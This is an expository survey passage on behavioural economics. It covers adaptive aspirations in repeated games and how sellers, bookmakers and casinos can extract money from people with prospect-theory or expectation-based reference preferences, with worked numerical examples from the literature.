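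Hu, Blettner and Bettis (2011), in *Adaptive aspirations*, extended earlier models by letting attitudes to risk change when performance is very good or very bad, and by adding different ways of choosing whom to compare oneself with. Their simulations suggest important differences from the earlier results. Ross (2023), in *Aspirations or survival*, found evidence that risk taking depends on which of two reference points has the decision maker's attention, and on the resources available relative to each. If so, a trader might change an agent's choices by redirecting the agent's attention, without moving her aspiration level.

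### How adaptation helps an agent learn

Adjusting a threshold over time can also correct a wrong starting level. DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, studied an agent who always picks the lottery most likely to reach her target. On average, her target equals the mean of her past results.

Suppose she can choose between two lotteries with normally distributed payoffs. One averages $8 with a standard deviation of $1, and the other averages $10 with a standard deviation of $10. If her target is $5, the first lottery reaches it 99.9% of the time and the second about 69%, so she picks the first. Her results then average about $8, and her target rises towards that figure. Once it passes about $7.78, the second lottery is more likely to reach it, and she switches. In the long run her target approaches $10, which the first lottery would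 reach only about 2% of the time. If she had kept her target at $5, she would have kept choosing the first lottery and earned an average of $2 less per round.

DellaVigna and LiCalzi prove that the decision maker eventually chooses the lottery with the highest average payoff, provided that all the lotteries have symmetric distributions and can in principle pay any amount. She is still cautious when she expects to beat her target and still gambles when she expects to miss it, but her target has moved to a level where these habits no longer lead her to choose a lottery with a lower average payoff.

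Their rule differs from Mira's in a way that matters for money pumps, because the agent's target settles down. She averages over her whole history, so each new result moves the target less than the last. Mira's β is constant, so the latest result always has the same weight and her threshold keeps moving as long as her results vary.

Learning also depends on how the agent chooses. DellaVigna and LiCalzi contrast their model with one by Börgers and Sarin, in which the agent becomes more likely to repeat a choice that met her target and less likely to repeat one that missed it. Her target adapts in much the same way, but she usually does not settle on the choice with the highest average payoff.

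Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Case Based Optimization*, give two properties that together lead an agent to the best option when it faces the same problem repeatedly. Its aspiration level must be realistic, meaning that it moves towards the best average performance so far, and ambitious, meaning that it either starts high or is raised from time to time. An agent with low aspirations might settle for the first tolerable option and never try the others. High aspirations keep it searching, and realism later brings them down to what the best option can deliver. Mira's threshold fell in much the same way, but it wasn't ambitious, so it didn't make her look for better offers first.

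### Two adaptive players

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each in a single game.

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, replaced this reasoning with satisficing. A player repeats an action as long as the payoff meets the player's aspiration level, and may switch if it falls short, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspirations follow past payoffs and occasionally receive a random shock. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time. Two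 agents with adaptive thresholds can therefore do better than two who choose the best reply to each other.

Adaptation speed matters more when the players want different outcomes. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applied the same rule to bargaining. The proposer chooses between an equal split, which gives each player 2, and a low offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

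Suppose the proposer aspires to 2.5 and the responder to 1.5, so that no division satisfies both. Each rejection pays zero and lowers both aspirations. If the proposer's aspiration falls by 10% a round and the responder's by 20%, then after two rounds the proposer still wants slightly more than 2, but the responder will settle for 0.96, so the low offer satisfies both. If the rates are swapped, the proposer will settle for 2 after one round, and the equal split satisfies both.

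Slow adapters had the same advantage in Napel's simulations. He started from a case in which both players closed 20% of the gap each round, as Mira does, and received a random shock about once in 20 rounds. They split equally about 62% of the time, the responder accepted a low offer about 37% of the time, and the responder rejected the offer only 1.5% of the time. When Napel varied each player's settings, a player earned more on average if its aspirations adjusted more slowly or if it was more reluctant to change its action after a major disappointment. When both players were this reluctant, rejections were more common and the players had less to share.

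Large and frequent shocks also helped the player who received them. An upward shock makes a player dissatisfied with the less favourable deal and may lead to a better one. The other player usually doesn't notice a downward shock, and so doesn't take advantage of it. This result would probably not carry over to Mira, because her trader watches for downward shocks, whereas Napel's players see only their own actions and payoffs and don't look for weaknesses in each other. Napel proposed having people play repeatedly against machines that follow his rule, and acknowledged that the people might discover how to exploit the machines.

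Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, found that in any steady state where two such players both keep to one action, each gets at least the payoff it could secure whatever the other did. Many starting aspirations lead to such states, and some of these states are efficient, meaning that neither player could gain without the other losing. The guaranteed payoff can be low, as it is for Napel's responder, who can secure only the 1 she gets by accepting the low offer.

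### Aspirations set by others

Comparison with others can also make agents better off. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, modelled an economy of many markets with two firms in each. A firm keeps its strategy while its profit meets its aspiration level and otherwise tries another. In the long run, its aspiration level must be at least the economy's average profit, because Dixon assumes that investors will not tolerate less.

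With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, suppose that the firms cooperate in half the markets and defect in the other half. Cooperating firms earn 2 and defecting firms earn 1, so the average profit is 1.5. The cooperating firms earn more than the average and carry on, while the defecting firms earn less and start to experiment. Some pairs happen to try cooperation together and stay with it, which raises the average further. Dixon proved that the share of cooperating markets approaches 100%, provided that some pair cooperates at some point and that experimenting firms always have some chance of trying each strategy. Cooperation here means collusion, so the firms gain at their customers' expense.

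The result depends on which profit the firms compare their own with. It no longer holds if they aspire to the highest profit that any single firm has ever earned. A lone defector has earned 3, so firms that cooperate and earn 2 are dissatisfied and abandon a strategy that served them well. The average profit can never exceed 2 in this example, so cooperating firms that aspire to the average are never dissatisfied.

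Whether the same agents keep meeting also matters. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied a large population whose members play a new partner every period and share an aspiration level based on a figure such as the average payoff. As the title indicates, cooperation is only partial. Dixon's firms, by contrast, face the same competitor throughout, so a firm that defects disappoints its competitor and soon has to deal with that competitor's search for something better.

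In *Aspirations and Inequality* (Genicot and Ray, 2016), the effect of an aspiration depends on how far it is from a person's present position. Aspirations moderately above someone's current standard of living tend to encourage investment, while much higher ones may lead to frustration. A person who gives up because her neighbours are too far ahead passes up a gain. When lasting growth is possible, a society may therefore become more equal or split into groups that keep growing apart, depending on where its members started.

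### Whether imitation counts as adaptive preference

If imitation were a form of adaptive preference, theorems like von Weizsäcker's might protect people who follow their rivals. His formal theory covers only tastes that depend on a person's own past consumption, but he argues that imitation works similarly. When preferences adapt, people who buy more of a good after a price cut come to like it more, so demand responds more strongly to price in the long run than in the short run. Imitation has the same effect, because people find a good more attractive once they see their neighbours buying it. He concludes that imitators would also have a fixed ranking V behind their choices and would not trade in cycles.

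This argument rests on an analogy and has no proof. Two kinds of preference can both make demand more responsive to prices and still differ in whether they allow cycles. If Mira's preferences were adaptive, she would still prefer the $120 item once she was used to it. She does prefer it as long as she keeps hearing that her rivals are at $120. But the trader changes the report as soon as she swaps, and she then prefers the $100 item and a dollar. By timing his reports to her trades, he makes her preferences the opposite of adaptive.

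A trader can run a money pump without false or selective reports. Suppose that Ann owns a teapot and her neighbour Bob owns a coffee maker, and each would pay a dollar to have what the other has now. The trader swaps the items and charges each of them a dollar. Ann now sees Bob with the teapot and wants it back, while Bob wants the coffee maker, so each pays another dollar to swap back. Both end up with what they started with, and each is $2 poorer. They imitate each other accurately, but no fixed ranking can explain why Ann first prefers the coffee maker and then the teapot.

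The cycle stops if the trader has a second coffee maker and sells it to Ann before Bob makes any trade. The neighbours then own the same thing and have no reason to trade. When people copy a neighbour whose own choice stays the same, or when a price cut leads everyone to buy the same good, imitation is closer to what von Weizsäcker has in mind. He acknowledges that the welfare economics of imitation is more complicated than his own case, because the way people influence one another can change, for instance with information technology. A trader also changes this influence, for his own profit, when he decides which of her rivals Mira hears about.

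## Theory: what a bookmaker can extract from a prospect-theory gambler

Omar and the three-bundle agent lost money on trades with certain outcomes. A bookmaker sells uncertain ones, which bring in a part of prospect theory that those examples left out. In the cumulative version of the theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a gambler multiplies the value of a prize by a decision weight rather than by its probability. For a prize with probability p, the weight is

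w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman's median subject had a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25, and valued a gain of x dollars at x^0.88. With these figures, a 1% chance of a prize gets a weight of about 5.5%. The gambler knows that the chance is 1%, but she gives it more weight than that when she chooses.

### Selling long shots

Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, proved that there is no limit to the average profit a firm can make by selling a gamble to a customer with prospect-theory preferences. The result holds for virtually every version of the value and weighting functions in use.

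One way to do it is to make the prize larger and rarer. Suppose a ticket pays c dollars on average, as a prize of c/p dollars with probability p. If gaining x is worth x^α, and p is small enough for the weight to be close to p^γ, the prize is worth about

p^γ · (c/p)^α = c^α · p^(γ − α)

When α is greater than γ, the value of a fair bet grows without limit as p shrinks, because the value of the prize rises faster than its weight falls. Tse (2016), in *Dynamic Economic Decision Problems under Behavioural Preferences and Market Imperfections*, proves this for fair bets that risk a fixed loss for an ever larger prize. If α is less than γ and losses have a floor, the value of a fair bet stays finite.

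Suppose Rosa has the median subject's preferences and counts the price of a ticket as a separate loss. Each ticket in the table pays out $1 on average.

| Chance of winning | Prize | Most that Rosa will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $1.48 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $6.67 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $27.58 |
| 1 in 100 million | $100 million | $113 |

For the million-dollar ticket, the weight is about 0.000219 and the prize has a subjective value of about 190,500, so the ticket has a value of 41.7 to her. Paying t dollars reduces her subjective value by 2.25 × t^0.88, which reaches 41.7 when t is $27.58, the most she would pay. If she used the true probability instead of the weight, she would pay at most 6 cents.

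Azevedo and Gottlieb also prove that for any gamble, there is another that both the firm and the customer prefer. For example, if Rosa pays $1.48 for the first ticket, a bookmaker can offer her the million-dollar one for $20. She likes it better, and his average profit rises from 48 cents to $19. Since someone can always improve on the current offer, standard models of a market with such customers have no equilibrium.

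Rosa's purchase is a single bad bargain, not a cycle of trades. One library catalogue lists Azevedo and Gottlieb's paper under subjects that include "Dutch books", which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Rosa's ticket is not a Dutch book, because she may win, and the bookmaker would then have to pay her a million dollars.

### Weighting alone is enough

Liu, Miller and Psomas, in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, keep only the probability weighting from prospect theory. Their buyer values every dollar equally, whether she gains or loses it, and her reference point doesn't affect her choices. The seller can still exploit her if she overweights even one probability.

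Suppose the gambler gives a 10% chance of winning a weight of 20%, and the 90% chance of losing a weight of 80%. She will accept a bet that pays her $100 with a 10% chance and otherwise costs her $24, since 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 24 = 0.8, which is positive. The bookmaker makes an average of 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 100, or $11.60. Because she values every dollar equally, she will also accept the bet at a thousand times the stakes, and the bookmaker then makes an average of $11,600.

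The seller can also keep the stakes small and repeat the bet. Liu and colleagues describe a seller who does this until he has taken as much as the buyer is willing to pay for an item, and then gives her the item free. In the example, a buyer who takes the $24 bet 100 times loses $1,160 on average and has about one chance in 500 of coming out ahead. This is closer to a money pump than Rosa's ticket, though the seller's profit is still not certain. The scheme also depends on the buyer considering each bet separately, because she would see all hundred bets together as an almost certain loss.

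Diminishing sensitivity can also let a bookmaker make large profits without any probability weighting. Dana, who values gains by their square root and losses at twice that, would accept $1 to take on a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay $10,000. The dollar is worth about 1 to her and the possible loss only 0.001 × 2 × 100, or 0.2, but she loses about $9 on average. With a one-in-10,000 chance of paying $1 million, the possible loss still counts for only 0.2, but her average loss is about $99. Overweighting small probabilities would make her more careful, because she would overweight rare losses too. With the median subject's weights, she would refuse the first contract.

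*On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers* (Hinnosaar, 2016) shows that a seller can build this kind of risk into an ordinary-looking auction. The highest bidder wins and pays either nothing or a very large sum, depending on the second-highest bid. The auction involves no lottery, and losing bidders pay nothing. For buyers who use true probabilities, Hinnosaar proves that the seller's possible profit is unlimited if and only if the pain per dollar of a loss falls towards zero as the loss grows.

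### What limits the seller

The most obvious limit is the buyer's wealth. Hinnosaar concludes that when buyers have finite budgets, those budgets, rather than the value of the good, mostly limit the seller's profit. He knows of no seller who uses his auction, and he notes that nobody can test in a laboratory whether people would accept such large risks.

Rules about what the seller may offer can also help limit profit. For example, *Gacha Game* (2022) lets payments run only from the buyer to the seller, because profit would otherwise be unbounded.

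Liu and colleagues compare restrictions on the seller, still assuming that every dollar has equal value. If he must set a fixed price and may randomise only which goods the buyer gets, and the possible bundles are nested inside one another, he can earn no more from a buyer who distorts probabilities than from one who uses the true ones. If he must sell a fixed bundle but may randomise the payment, he can still profit from an optimistic buyer, though he can no longer pay her anything. His extra profit is limited if the weight she gives to the chance of having to pay never falls below a fixed fraction of its true probability. Hinnosaar's auction suggests that these protections would weaken if larger losses hurt her less per dollar.

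### A plan made at the casino door

Rosa's ticket involves only one decision. In *A Model of Casino Gambling*, Barberis (2009) considered a gambler who decides after every bet whether to continue. The casino offers up to five bets, each with an even chance of winning or losing $10. When the gambler leaves, he judges his total gain or loss relative to the wealth he arrived with, so his reference point stays fixed all evening.

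In one of Barberis's examples, α is 0.95, λ is 1.5 and γ is 0.5 for both gains and losses. A single bet is worth about −1.6 to this gambler, so he would refuse it on its own. But he can plan to play five bets and leave early if he loses the first or if his winnings later fall back to zero.

| Final result | Probability | Weight | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins $50 | 1/32 | 0.131 | 5.39 |
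| Wins $30 | 3/32 | 0.082 | 2.07 |
| Wins $10 | 2/32 | 0.030 | 0.27 |
| Breaks even | 10/32 | – | 0 |
| Loses $10 | 16/32 | 0.354 | −4.73 |

The total is 3.00, so he goes in. His plan to stop early when he loses and carry on when he wins turns a series of even bets into something like a lottery ticket. The chance of winning $50 is about 3%, but he gives it a weight of 13%.

After four wins, his chance of reaching $50 has risen to 50%, but he gives it a weight of only 35%. Leaving with $40 is worth 33.3 to him and playing the last bet is worth 30.9, so he leaves, although he had planned to stay.

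If he loses the first bet, leaving is worth −13.4. One more bet, which would bring him back to zero or down to −$20, is worth −9.1, so he stays although he had planned to leave. Diminishing sensitivity makes the second $10 of loss hurt less than the first. Large losses also deterred him before he started playing because they were unlikely and he overweighted them, but now they are more likely and lose that extra weight. He roughly reverses his plan, playing as long as he can when he is losing and stopping once he has won a significant amount.

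Barberis tried 8,000 combinations of the three parameters. The gambler enters the casino in 1,813 of them, and in 1,021 of those he plans to stay longer when winning than when losing. In all 1,021 cases, a naive gambler does roughly the opposite of what he planned. A sophisticated gambler who cannot prevent his change of mind enters in only 753 cases. If he can prevent it, for example by bringing little cash and leaving his bank card at home, he enters whenever the naive gambler does and follows his plan. The median subject would refuse a casino with five rounds but would enter one with 26 or more.

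With even bets, none of this costs the gambler anything on average. With a house edge, each extra round loses money on average, and Barberis found that naive gamblers usually stay longer than those who keep to their plans. He also modeled a market in which casinos depend on these longer stays. Each casino spends $2 per customer and gives a 46.5% chance of winning each $10 bet, so a customer loses an average of 70 cents a round.

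Customers who keep to their plans lose $1.43 each, less than they cost to serve. The casino has as many naive customers, and must take about $2.57 from each of them to break even. It could not rely on this revenue if it sold the planned gamble as a single ticket, because naive customers might buy the ticket and then be unable to stray from the plan.

### The gambler who never stops

Barberis's gambler stops when he is ahead partly because a casino with five even bets soon has no long shots left to offer. Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End*, asked what happens when long shots are always available. They first proved that if probability weighting is strong enough relative to loss aversion, at any level of wealth the gambler wants to take some small, lottery-like bet, even at slightly unfair odds. With the median subject's weights and loss aversion, the chance of winning such a bet can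 be as high as 7.2%.

A gambler can create a bet of this kind by choosing when to quit. Suppose Rosa has $1,000 and is playing a fair game for small stakes. For simplicity, let each dollar gained be worth 1 to her and each dollar lost −2.25, with her probability weights as before. She plans to quit when she reaches either $999 or $1,099, which gives her a 1% chance of winning $99 and a 99% chance of losing $1. She gives these outcomes weights of 0.055 and 0.945, so she values the plan at about 3.3 and starts to play.

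The gambler will probably drop to $999, where she planned to quit. If her reference point is still $1,000, quitting is worth −2.25 to her. But a new plan, to quit at $998 or $1,098, is worth about 1.2, so she carries on. At $998 she finds another plan of the same kind. She also carries on if she reaches $1,099, because a small further risk for a large further gain is attractive there too.

Ebert and Strack prove that a naive gambler of this kind never stops, even when the game is very unfavourable. In a casino with a house edge, she plays until she is bankrupt. She comes up with each new plan herself, so no trader has to mislead her or time his offers, as Mira's trader did.

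The theorem concerns games that move continuously and have no end date, but the result can also hold in a short game if the last bet is a long shot. One of Ebert and Strack's examples is a $1 bet on a single number in French roulette, which wins $35 once in 37 spins on average. The median subject values the possible win at about 2.18 and the possible loss at about −2.02. She will therefore bet on every spin, although she loses nearly 3 cents per spin on average.

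The same reasoning can make an investor pass up a gain. If Rosa holds an option she could exercise today for a profit, she always sees a plan that looks better than exercising it now, so she never exercises it and ends up with nothing.

Ebert and Strack regard these predictions as unrealistic and treat them as a problem for theories that combine probability weighting with naivety. Gamblers would stop if they weighted probabilities less strongly, foresaw their changes of mind, or had access only to large and fairly even bets.

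How long a naive agent wants to gamble also depends on how the agent weights outcomes. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) gives examples in which a naive agent who overweights very good outcomes wants to continue forever, while one who underweights good outcomes and overweights bad ones may stop at once.

### Tossing a coin to decide

Ebert and Strack's proof compares quitting now with one well-chosen plan to continue. Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017) pointed out in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context* that the gambler could also leave the decision partly to chance, which can lead her to stop voluntarily.

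Suppose Rosa, at $1,000, uses a random device that gives her a 10% chance of quitting at once, and otherwise follows her original plan. Her chance of winning $99 falls from 1% to 0.9%, which lowers its weight only from 0.055 to 0.052. Her chance of losing $1 falls from 99% to 89.1%, which lowers its weight much more, from 0.945 to 0.764. The new plan is worth 3.44, compared with 3.34 for the original.

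So even though continuing is better than quitting, a plan that sometimes has her quit may be better still. If that is true of her best plan at some level of wealth, she may stop there. Henderson and colleagues' argument requires the weighting of nearly certain losses to be strong relative to the weighting of rare gains. It also requires her to obey the device. If the device selects quitting and she reconsiders, she is back at $1,000 with the same attractive plan.

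*When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) studies a casino with a closing time and gamblers who can randomise their decision to stop. In one of its cases, a naive gambler never stops while he is losing, even though he can randomise. Under common assumptions about probability weighting, he quits one round before closing time if he is ahead and plays the last round if he is behind.

### The effect of a house edge

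In a fair casino with no closing time, a gambler can aim for ever larger wins, much as the bookmaker offered Rosa ever larger prizes. Barberis notes that the value the gambler sees in playing is unlimited when α exceeds γ, even if the casino caps his losses.

A house edge can make the value of playing finite. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, proved this for gamblers who keep to their plans and bet $1 at a time with less than an even chance of winning. The result holds under several common weighting functions, including Tversky and Kahneman's. A weighting function proposed by Prelec doesn't meet the condition used in the proof, so the value may still be unlimited under that function.

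The limit arises because large wins become rare much faster than they grow, and even heavily overweighting small probabilities cannot make up for that. In a fair game, the chance of getting $100 ahead before falling $1 behind is 1 in 101, and the chance of getting $1,000 ahead is 1 in 1,001. If the chance of winning each bet is 49%, these chances fall to about 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 6 quintillion.

In one of Hu and Zhou's examples, which uses different preferences from Rosa's, reducing the chance of winning from 50% to 49% cuts the value of playing from 0.063 to 0.006. The gambler still enters but leaves after five or six rounds on average. With the median subject's preferences, he stays out if the chance of winning is below 35.63%. A naive gambler would also stay out, because he makes the same calculation when deciding whether to enter. But this protects him only from very bad odds, and Barberis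 notes that a blackjack player who knows the basic strategy has close to an even chance.

The result does not limit what a bookmaker can charge for a ticket he designs himself, because he can sell Rosa any combination of prize and probability directly. Hu and Zhou's gambler has to build a long shot out of many unfavourable $1 bets, and the house edge applies to each of them.

### Fixing the reference point or fixing the plan

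None of these results requires a moving reference point. Barberis's gambler has the same reference point all evening and still abandons his plan. Ebert and Strack's theorem holds for any reference point, including one that moves over time, provided the gambler treats it as fixed at each decision. If Rosa's reference point had fallen with her wealth to $999, quitting there would have been worth 0 and a new plan 3.3, so she would have kept gambling, as she did with her original reference point.

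A fixed limit on losses would have helped her more. If she had brought only $1 to the casino, she would have gone home after losing it, whatever she compared her wealth with. Barberis's advice to leave the bank card at home works the same way, by fixing when the gambler stops rather than how he judges his results. Such a limit would do less against the seller of a single ticket, because Rosa has nothing to regret until she has paid. It would cap her loss, but she would still think a ticket within the limit was worth the price.

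A real gambler who keeps betting after a loss might have a reference point that has not yet adjusted to the loss, or might, like Rosa, keep betting wherever the reference point is. An experiment on moving standards therefore has to separate their effect from that of probability weighting, for example by offering choices between sure outcomes.

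## Theory: reference points set by the agent's own expectations

Dana's reference point moved for reasons outside her control, and Mira's threshold followed whatever a trader told her. People also compare results with what they expected, and their expectations depend partly on their own plans. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) assumes that recent expectations alone set the reference point. In one of its examples, someone who misses a concert she was counting on feels a loss, even though she has lost nothing she owned. A merchant who expects to sell her stock doesn't mind parting with it, but a failed sale feels to her like losing money.

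### The model

A person who expected r and gets c has a utility of

u(c, r) = Σ mₖ(cₖ) + Σ μ(mₖ(cₖ) − mₖ(rₖ))

The sums run over the goods, including money, and m is the intrinsic value of each. In the simplest version, μ(x) is ηx for a gain and ηλx for a loss. The mug buyer judged trades the same way, except that she compared them with what she owned. If the person was unsure what to expect, she compares the result with each possibility and averages the comparisons, weighted by probability. For example, if she thought she was equally likely to pay $15 or $20, paying $17 is a $2 loss compared with $15 and a $3 gain compared with $20, and each comparison counts for half. The model uses true probabilities, so it leaves out the overweighting that made Rosa buy long shots.

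Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly, so a person cannot expect to do something she knows she will not want to do when the time comes. A plan is a personal equilibrium if she wants to carry it out once she expects to. If several plans qualify, she picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is called her preferred personal equilibrium.

### Two plans that confirm themselves

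Nora is thinking of buying a pair of shoes that cost $120 and are worth $100 to her. Her η is 1 and her λ is 3, so she would ask for twice an item's intrinsic value to give it up if she had expected to keep it.

If she expects to buy the shoes, buying them is worth 100 − 120 = −20. Going home without them feels like gaining $120 but losing shoes she was counting on, which is worth 120 − 3 × 100 = −180, so she buys them. If she expects to go home without the shoes, going home is worth 0. Buying them would feel like gaining shoes and losing money, and is worth (100 − 120) + (100 − 3 × 120) = −280, so she goes home without them.

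Both plans are therefore personal equilibria, and the same is true at any price between $50 and $200. Her preferred plan at $120 is not to buy, since 0 is better than −20. When she knows the price in advance, she prefers to buy only if it is $100 or less. Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that if nothing is uncertain, a loss-averse person who follows her preferred plan chooses whatever has the highest intrinsic value, as if she were not loss averse.

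A seller can earn more by misleading Nora about the price. Car dealers sometimes promise a very low price and raise it once the customer has got used to the idea of buying. If Nora expects to pay $80, she will still pay up to $140 when the price rises. But if she expects to pay $20, she will pay no more than $110, because the higher price looks worse by comparison. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore warn that too low an offer may backfire.

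### How occasional sales raise the regular price

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2011), in *Regular Prices and Sales*, showed that a seller can get more than $100 from Nora without deceiving her. Suppose a shop she visits anyway sells the shoes for $50 on a random 10% of visits and $115 on the rest. The shop announces these odds and keeps to them.

Nora would be best off never buying, but she cannot expect to stick to that plan. If she expected to go without the shoes and then found them at $50, buying would be worth (100 − 50) + (100 − 150) = 0, the same as leaving, and by assumption she buys when indifferent. If the price were a cent lower, she would strictly prefer to buy. That leaves two plans she might carry out.

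| Plan | Average payment | Intrinsic value, less payment | Expected gains and losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy (she would break this plan at $50) | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy only at $50 | $5 | 5 | −27 | −22 |
| Buy at either price | $108.50 | −8.5 | −11.7 | −20.2 |

If she buys only during sales, she never knows whether she will come home with shoes, and the disappointment of missing them outweighs the pleasure of getting them. Buying at either price removes that uncertainty, so she prefers it, even though she pays $8.50 more on average than the shoes are worth to her. The shop could raise the regular price to about $116.67, and her average payment to $110, before she changed her mind.

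The seller can earn more by varying the sale price. Knowing that she will buy at $50 makes Nora a little more attached to the shoes, so she will also buy at a slightly higher sale price, which makes her more attached still. With her values of η and λ, the seller charges the regular price about 62% of the time under Heidhues and Kőszegi's most profitable scheme. For shoes worth $100, the sale prices range from $50 to about $81, the regular price is about $156, and the average payment is about $122.

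Nora understands the scheme, but when she sees the shoes at $50, her expectations are already set. She has no reason at that moment to consider how her willingness to buy at $50 raises her hopes on every other visit. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that she would be better off if she could expect never to buy and stick to that.

Their result assumes that the seller knows exactly what the shoes are worth to the customer. A customer who valued them at $300 would be happy with these prices. The result also assumes that the customer judges shoes and money separately. If she considered only her overall surplus from the purchase, she would never pay more than $100.

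Competition can protect her too. If two shops with similar costs announce their prices before she decides which to visit, each does best by charging a steady price equal to its average cost, because she dislikes uncertainty and will go elsewhere to avoid it. If finding out the price takes enough effort, a sale cannot tempt her into the shop, so even a monopolist charges a single price. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest that differences in this effort explain why supermarkets hold frequent sales and cinemas rarely do. The pattern fits their theory, but we can't infer from it whether shoppers pay more than the goods are worth to them.

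### Bait and switch

Rosato (2013), in *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers*, applied the idea to a shop selling two similar products. In one of his examples, a shop in Berkeley offered black Converse shoes for $24.99 while supplies lasted and every other colour for $54.99, $10 more than usual. A customer who arrives hoping for the black pair and finds it gone pays the higher price for another colour, rather than go home with nothing, to limit her disappointment.

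If Nora likes both colours equally, a 10% chance of finding black shoes at $50 and a certain supply of red ones at $115 put her in the same position as the random sale. Rosato's shop does not lie either, since it announces that stocks are limited. Some customers get the bargain, but on average customers lose. Rosato also found that the shop tends to use the better product as the bait, because missing out on it hurts more. This could explain why the electronics chain Best Buy advertised a television for $599.99 that had a sharper screen than one it was selling for $799.99.

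American rules on bait advertising allow such offers as long as the seller discloses the limited supply. Rosato argues that these rules may therefore leave consumers worse off, since in his model the bait works because customers know the odds.

### From a bad bargain to a cycle

To turn Nora's bad bargain into a cycle, a trader would have to get the shoes back cheaply.

With known prices, he could do this if he could choose which plan she expected to follow. Once she owns the shoes, a plan to sell them for $80 also confirms itself. Selling as expected is worth 80 to her, while keeping the shoes is worth (100 + 100) − 3 × 80 = −40. He could therefore sell her the shoes at $120, buy them back at $80 and start again. Nora avoids this if she follows her preferred plan each time, because she then buys only at $100 or less and sells only at $100 or more.

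With uncertain prices, her preferred plan doesn't protect her. Heidhues and Kőszegi discuss only purchases, but their reasoning also applies to resale. Suppose the trader offers Nora $200 for the shoes 10% of the time and $67 the rest of the time. She cannot expect to keep them whatever happens, because she would sell at $200 even if she had never thought of selling. That gives her some hope of getting money for the shoes, and she prefers selling at whichever price he offers to being unsure whether she will sell. On average, she paid $108.50 and receives about $80, so she loses about $28 a round. The trader's profit is not certain, because in one round out of 100 he sells at $50 and buys back at $200, but over many rounds he will almost certainly make a profit.

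Nora falls into this cycle only if she plans the purchase and the resale separately. If she expected the whole cycle, she would expect to end up without shoes and would not be attached to them. She would then rather walk away on finding them at $115, so the cycle is not a personal equilibrium. Correct expectations therefore rule out the cycle only if they cover the whole series of trades, and Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that people often look at one decision at a time. Even foresight over the whole series would not stop Nora from overpaying for shoes she means to keep.

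### Managing one's own expectations

Because a lower reference point makes any result feel better, Nora has a reason to expect little. Rational expectations limit how little she can expect, since she knows she will buy at $50. If she could convince herself that she would always leave the shop empty-handed, she would buy the shoes at $50 and refuse them at $115, and the sales scheme would lose money on her if the shop's costs were above $50. But she would also refuse them at a steady price of $80 and pass up a gain of $20. If she instead convinced herself that she would always come home with shoes, she would never miss a good offer but might pay up to $200.

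Even a fully rational shopper may not start with the best plan. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Web Appendix for "Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans"* points out that people are unlikely to hold correct beliefs about everything from birth, and that changing a belief can itself feel like a gain or a loss. According to Heidhues and Kőszegi, if a customer already expects to buy and finds that expectation hard to give up, the seller may not need to offer sales.

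Committing early is another way to avoid disappointment, but it can also cost money. Suppose Nora faces an even chance of losing $100, and an insurer offers full cover for $90. If she can still decide at the last moment, she will not buy it. Even if she had expected to buy it, going without would give her an even chance of saving the $90 and an even chance of losing only $10 more than the premium. She therefore stays uninsured, which is worth −100 to her, counting both the average loss of $50 and the expected disappointment. If she commits to buying the cover early enough to get used to paying for it, it is worth −90. She is then better off, although she pays $40 more than her average loss.

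Kőszegi and Rabin find in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* that early commitment can raise a person's expected utility in this way. It can also raise the price an insurer can charge. When she commits early, Nora pays $90 for cover that pays out $50 on average, whereas at the last moment she would have paid at most about $67.

She may also try to avoid news. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, extended the model so that people feel gains and losses whenever their beliefs about the future change. Utility in period t is

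uₜ = m(cₜ) + Σ γ(t,τ) · n(Fₜ(τ), Fₜ₋₁(τ))

Here Fₜ(τ) is what she believes in period t about her consumption in period τ, n is her feeling of gain or loss from the change in that belief since the previous period, and γ is the weight of that feeling. The sum runs over the present and all later periods. The weight is 1 for present consumption and may be smaller for consumption further in the future.

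Suppose Nora has an even chance of winning a prize worth $100 to her. If she waits for the result, her expected feelings of gain and loss total −50. If she first gets a hint that is right 75% of the time, and early news affects her as strongly as the result itself, the total falls to −62.5. The hint may raise her hopes before she loses, and the disappointment outweighs the pleasure. She would rather not hear the hint unless early news affects her less than half as strongly as the result. She would prefer to learn everything at once, as early as possible.

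Avoiding news can cost money. *Reference-dependent asset pricing with a stochastic consumption-dividend ratio* (De Gennaro Aquino, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Pagel in which an investor with these preferences avoids bad news by checking and rebalancing her portfolio less often, or by paying someone else to manage it.

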